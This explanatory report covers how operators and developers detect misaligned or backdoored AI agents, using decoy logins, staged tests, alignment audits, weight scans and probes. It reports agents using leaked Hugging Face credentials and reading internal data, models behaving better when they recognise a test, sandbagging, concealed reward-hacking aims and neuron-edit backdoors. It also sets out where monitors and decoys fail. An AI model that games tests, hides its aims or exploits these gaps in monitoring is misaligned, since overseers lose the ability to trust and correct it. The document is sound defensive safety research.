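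The retailer could leave the login for a fake payments account in a folder that its agents can read, and set up an alert that pages someone if anything tries to use it. The decoy costs little and can stay in place for years.

Decoys might have helped Hugging Face in July 2026. According to OpenAI, on 10 July one of its agents found 14 Hugging Face credentials that users had exposed in a public dataset, confirmed that they worked, and passed them on to other agents. About 19 hours later, agents first read Hugging Face's internal data. If Hugging Face had planted a decoy credential in that dataset, the agent would probably have tried it too, giving the company most of a day's warning.

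OpenAI says it is adding "deception-based tripwires" to its research systems, along with automated programs that regularly test whether its controls work. Because the July agents tried whatever credentials they found, their behavior is good evidence that decoys can catch reckless agents, but not that decoys can catch patient ones.

### What a touched decoy proves

Using a decoy login is weaker evidence of bad intent in an AI agent than in an employee, because curiosity and error are more plausible explanations. Agents often open files they don't need, and one of those files may contain the decoy. An agent whose own password has expired may also try any other password it finds to finish the job. That would be overstepping, but it would not show that the agent has an aim that outlasts the task.

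How much a touched decoy proves depends on how often innocent agents touch it. Suppose the retailer puts the chance that an agent is misaligned at 1%, and that over a year 30% of misaligned agents and 1% of innocent ones would try the fake login. If an agent tries it, the chance that the agent is misaligned rises to

(0.01 × 0.3) / (0.01 × 0.3 + 0.99 × 0.01) ≈ 23%.

Suppose instead that the alert goes off when an agent opens the file, and that half of misaligned agents and a fifth of innocent ones would open it. An alert would then raise the chance that the agent is misaligned to only about 2.5%. The retailer should therefore set the alert to go off when an agent uses the login, and treat an opened file as background information.

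A 23% chance justifies suspending the agent and investigating. The investigators can restore the agent as it was just before the event, give it a working password and run the task again. If it now ignores the decoy login, it probably used it the first time because it was stuck. They should also read what the agent told its users. A good employee who found an exposed password would report it, so an agent that uses the password and leaves this out of its report is a much stronger warning sign.

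An untouched decoy proves less than one an agent has used. A misaligned agent may not have found the decoy, may have no use for what it offers, may have recognised it as a decoy, or may be waiting. The retailer can check its storage log to see which agents found it. If only 40 of its 300 agents opened the folder, the decoy has not tested the other 260. Even if none of those 40 took the bait, the true rate among agents like them could be as high as about 7%, because at that rate a group of 40 would still produce no cases about one time in twenty.

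The choice of decoy also limits what the test can show. An agent whose hidden aim is to favour its developer's products has no reason to touch a payments login. To test for that aim, the retailer would have to stage a situation in which the agent could favour those products.

### Staged situations and trust

The retailer might ask the agent to compare its developer's product with a rival's and add, falsely, that nobody will check the result. As with tests before release, the model may recognise the test and behave better. An operator has some advantage over a developer here, because it can place one staged detail among genuine tasks and documents.

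*Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review of Google DeepMind's approach to interpretability, describes evidence that a model's recognition that it is being tested can greatly affect its results. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0% for misalignment on a set of tests. When researchers subtracted the pattern of internal activity associated with awareness of being tested, the score rose to 8%. The model therefore probably scored 0% partly because it recognised the tests. But interfering with a model's internal activity can also cause odd behaviour, so 8% is not necessarily the rate of misalignment in real work.

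Staging situations also means deceiving the agent, which creates risks that are easy to overlook. Operators need agents to act on what they are told. If a company often stages emergencies, its agents may come to treat real ones as exercises, and an agent that mistakes a real database for a fake one may be careless with it. Later models could learn the same suspicion if developers train them on records of the exercises. Staged situations can also mislead people. An accountant who finds a payment to an invented supplier may lose a day investigating it or suspect a colleague of fraud.

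Leaving a fake login in a folder is less deceptive and less damaging than sending the agent a message that tells it something false. Operators should avoid faking the channel agents use to report problems, because an agent with reason to doubt the channel may stop using it. Investigators also need a private list of everything they stage, so that they can tell staged items from real events and remove the staged items afterwards.

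The operator could also tell its agents that its systems contain decoys, without saying where. This is more honest, and it might deter misconduct. But good behaviour then becomes weaker evidence of good aims, because an agent may be behaving well only to avoid the decoys. An operator that mainly wants to prevent harm should probably accept this, but one trying to discover whether a model has hidden aims might not.

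### Alignment audits

An alignment audit is a structured search for hidden aims or behaviours in a model. The auditor questions the model, forms a hypothesis from its answers and then tests that hypothesis, much as a threat hunter does with records.

In an early experiment, described in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (March 2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden reward-hacking objective, then trained it further to conceal that objective. According to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), four teams of people investigated the model without knowing the objective, and three found it. An audit can therefore succeed against a model trained to hide something, but four attempts on a single model are too few to estimate the usual success rate well. It could be anywhere from about 19% to 99%.

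An audit's success can depend on what kind of access the auditors have. Sheshadri and colleagues cite another auditing game, by Taylor and colleagues, in which access to outputs alone was not enough to identify models that were sandbagging, or deliberately performing below their ability.

Human teams cannot repeat an auditing game once they know the answer, so researchers have turned to AI auditors. Sheshadri and colleagues built a benchmark for these auditors from 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours. One model subtly favoured Russia's geopolitical interests when discussing policy, and another gave Anthropic researchers only positive feedback. The researchers instilled each behaviour in some models with example conversations and in others with documents describing it. They also trained the models not to admit the behaviour, using a more effective method for half of them.

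The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and ended each investigation with ten guesses. An investigation counted as a success if any guess was right.

| What the auditor could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus many varied texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus many varied prompts that make the model write a user's next message | 53.2% |
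| Chat, plus many varied openings that the model's answers must begin with | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus results from Petri, an automated testing tool | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus changes to internal activity meant to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools used a second AI model to write the prompts. When the auditor had to write its own prompts, the same techniques were no better than ordinary chat. The auditor never used text continuation in two-thirds of the investigations that offered it without this help.

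Extra tools could also do harm. Auditors with Petri's results questioned the model about a third as often, and half of them used their questions to follow up ideas taken from Petri. Models whose activity had been shifted towards honesty often confessed to misalignment they did not have, which sent auditors after false leads. An operator should therefore not treat a model's confession as proof, especially when investigators have altered the model to obtain it.

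As with searches of records, changing the method may help more than repeating it. In one group of models, ordinary chat exposed a hidden bias against AI regulation in only 1 of 16 attempts, while two of the tools with varied prompts each exposed it in 15. Petri was better than ordinary chat at finding models that deferred to mistaken users (41 of 64 attempts against 17), but worse at finding a planted concern for animal welfare (37 against 60). An operator that averaged these results would not see that each tool misses different behaviors.

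The benchmark cannot measure how often an auditor would wrongly flag a sound model. Every model in it had a planted behaviour, and the auditor was told to find one and had ten guesses. An operator would need to know the false-alarm rate before acting on an audit, and could measure it by also auditing models it has good reason to trust.

### What planted behaviours can show

The main objection to these results is that planted behaviours may be unusually easy to find. Sheshadri and colleagues accept that their models had narrow extra training, and cite work by Minder and colleagues showing that such training changes a small, interpretable part of a model's internal activity. An aim that developed gradually over a long training run might be spread more widely, without producing such a distinct change.

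The benchmark results support the objection. Averaged across tools, auditors succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest group of models, which had learned their behaviour from documents and received the weaker training against admitting it. They succeeded 22.2% of the time on the hardest group, which had learned from example conversations and received the stronger training, and no tool there beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. If success does not carry over from one group of models with planted behaviour to another, we should not assume it will carry over to models with aims that nobody planted.

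However, researchers had deliberately trained these models to deny their behaviour, and a model whose aims arose by accident might be less practised at hiding them. Haiku 4.5 is also much weaker than the best models of late 2026, so current auditors would probably do better, though current models may be harder to audit. Without planted cases, there would also be no way to compare tools.

Each side has a point, but the objection matters more when choosing a sensitivity. An operator could reasonably use AuditBench to decide which tools to try first, but should not put the 58% into a dwell-time calculation. The difference between the groups shows that the figure depends heavily on how a model got its aims, which the operator does not know.

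OpenAI now plans audits to look for problems that its existing tests miss. The plan includes models that it uses only internally or to train other models. This is sensible because an employee's agent can be dangerous even if the public never uses the underlying model, and a model with hidden aims might pass them on to models it helps train.

### Scanning a model for tampering

Tampering leaves a trace in a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it turns input into output. In November 2026, Microsoft researchers showed that changing fewer than ten of a model's neurons, its small computing units, could make an agent run an attacker's command when a particular trigger appeared. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* that the company has not seen attackers use the technique.

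Ordinary testing would probably miss such a change. The paper *Lazare, veni foras* (2026) reports that the original model solved 41 of 88 computing tasks on a benchmark, and two edited versions solved 37 each. That difference is too small to make anyone suspect a backdoor.

Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reported that advanced AI agents can detect these edits. The researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 114 edited models and 103 untouched ones, one at a time. The agents could inspect each model's weights and run it for up to two hours, but had no original to compare it with and no hint of where to look. The researchers also built a statistical detector that combines five measurements of the weights, two of them based on how AI auditors had recognised edits. They tested it on 35 edited and 31 clean models.

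The last two columns apply Bayes' rule to an example in which the operator initially thinks there is a 2% chance that someone has edited the model.

| Method | Edited models flagged | Clean models flagged | Chance of an edit after a flag | Chance of an edit without a flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical detector | 91% | 9.7% | 16% | 0.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 73% | 1.0% | 60% | 0.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 56% | 1.9% | 37% | 0.9% |

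The detector finds the most edits, but most of its flags would be false alarms at this level of suspicion. Astra's flags are much more convincing. Astra never declared a model clean, and it reached no decision on 102 of the 103 clean models. Opus correctly cleared 96 of them, but it also cleared 47 of the edited models, so a clean verdict from Opus is less reassuring than no decision from Astra.

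An operator could use the detector first and have Astra examine whatever it flags. If the two tools' errors were unrelated, a model that both flagged would have about a 94% chance of having been edited. These percentages are rough, because the false-alarm rates rest on three clean models for the detector, one for Astra and two for Opus. The detector's actual false-alarm rate could plausibly be from 2% to 26%.

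The objection about planted cases is weaker here, since a person would also have planted a real backdoor. But a real attacker might use a different technique. All 114 edited models came from one family of edits to three original models, with 19 variations for each combination of model and trigger type. Some models in the detector's test set were probably very similar to models in its training set, which would make the detector look better than it is. *Lazare, veni foras* acknowledges that researchers still need to test detection on other kinds of edits.

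Comparing the weights with a trusted original is more reliable. Pogorelec explains that legitimate further training usually changes weights broadly, while an implant tends to make large changes in a few places. Microsoft recommends making the comparison before deployment and after every update. But Microsoft researcher Dimitris Papailiopoulos warns that "no scan can prove beyond any doubt that a model is safe".

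The operator also has to know that its original is genuine. A developer can attach a cryptographic signature to a record of where a model came from and how it was later trained. The signature lets the operator check who signed the model and whether anyone has changed it since, but the operator still has to trust the signer. Comparing the two copies cannot reveal hidden aims from the original training, because both copies would have them. It also cannot reveal aims that an agent acquired through its notes.

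### Probes and readable internal activity

When a model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers at each stage of the calculation, which researchers call its internal activity. A probe is a simple classifier trained on those numbers to recognise something about what the model is doing.

Suppose the developer of the retailer's agent wants a probe for slanted product comparisons. It collects 1,000 honest comparisons and 1,000 that it told the model to slant, and saves the internal activity from each. For a list of activity *h*, the probe calculates

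score = *w* · *h* + *b*,

where *w* gives each number in the list a weight, the dot means multiplying the numbers by their weights and adding the results, and *b* is a constant. Training adjusts *w* and *b* until slanted comparisons usually score above zero and honest ones below it. The developer can then calculate the score while the agent works, at very little expense.

This could expose deception that the agent's text does not reveal. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, from the research group FAR.AI, argues that monitors that read only outputs cannot use internal knowledge that a model does not express. Sheshadri and colleagues also cite earlier work in which probes detected when models with planted backdoors were about to misbehave.

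But planted cases are an especially serious problem for probes, because probes are trained on them as well as tested on them. The developer's probe may have learned to detect an instruction to slant a comparison, which a genuinely biased agent would not have received. A probe may also detect nothing if the activity linked to a hidden aim appears only when the trigger is present. Hunters would then have to combine the probe with staged situations.

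FAR.AI hopes robust detectors could help developers produce aligned models as well as find misaligned ones. That would be valuable, but a developer that rewards a model for low probe scores can no longer be sure what a low score means. Such a developer should keep at least one probe out of training and use it only to check the model.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method that turns a model's internal activity, recorded as numbers, into readable text. The method trains two models together. The first describes the numbers in words, and the second tries to rebuild the numbers from that description alone. The closer the match, the more information the description must have carried. Unlike with a probe, an investigator doesn't need to decide in advance what to look for. However,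 the training rewards accurate reconstruction and doesn't directly reward truthful descriptions, so investigators have to confirm what they read by other means.

The method has produced some of the best evidence against the objection about planted cases. When Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release, the descriptions indicated that the model sometimes treated a situation as a test without saying so. Nobody had planted this behavior, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues confirmed the finding with independent methods. The finding shows that tools of this kind can detect something that arose in training. However, awareness of a test is not a hidden aim, and the auditors already had reason to look for it because the model often mentioned tests openly.

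AI auditors also did better with the method than without it on the deliberately misaligned model from the experiment by Marks and colleagues, and could succeed without seeing the data that had made the model misaligned. Results in AuditBench were less encouraging for other tools that read or change a model's internal activity. On its easiest group of models, the average success rate with five such tools was 46.9%, compared with 40.2% for ordinary chat. On models with the stronger training against admissions, the tools did slightly worse than chat.

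Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted from its long-term goal of fully understanding how models work to research that could help with safety within about 18 months. Some monitors in production are now based on the team's tools for translating model activity into text, but the tools are not yet reliable enough to be the main defence. The team also uses its methods to investigate why models misbehaved in real incidents.

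Tools that read a model's internal activity are becoming more necessary because written reasoning is less informative than it used to be. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought less monitorable than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither finding is evidence that these tools work well enough yet.

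Google DeepMind's interpretability team made a similar change, which *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes as a move from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving problems directly and measuring the results. *Balancing Rigor and Utility* supports the move but asks how researchers would notice if a stand-in task stopped reflecting the real goal. The same question applies to planted behaviours, because auditors could get better at finding them without getting better at finding accidental ones.

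### Who can use each method

| Method | What it requires | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Decoys | Control over the systems where the agent works | The operator |
| Staged situations and audits by conversation | The ability to run the agent many times | Developer or customer |
| Audits that use raw text or fixed openings | Control over the exact input format | Developer, and customers whose interface allows it |
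| Scanning for tampering | The weights, and ideally a trusted original | Developer, or anyone who runs a downloaded model |
| Probes and translation of internal activity | The weights and the means to record activity as the model runs | Developer, or a skilled team with a downloaded model |
| Searching for the source of an aim in training | The training data | Usually only the developer |

If the retailer reaches its model through a developer's online service, it can't inspect the weights, but it can still plant decoys and audit the agent by conversation. AuditBench's results suggest that lacking the weights limits an audit less than one might expect, since the best tools it tested did not use them. The retailer should give the audited copy the agent's real notes and instructions, because a developer that audits a fresh copy without them could miss an aim the agent acquired while deployed.

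A retailer that downloads an open model can use nearly everything in the table, if it has the staff. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have released trained translation models for several popular open models, which removes some of the work. But more parties handle a downloaded model before it reaches the retailer, so the retailer should first compare it with the developer's signed original.

Developers have the most access to the model but know the least about how a particular customer's agent normally behaves. If an agent uses the retailer's decoy login and the retailer finds no innocent explanation, it should send the developer the task, the notes and the records. The developer can then rerun the event while recording the model's internal activity, and find out whether other customers' agents would do the same.
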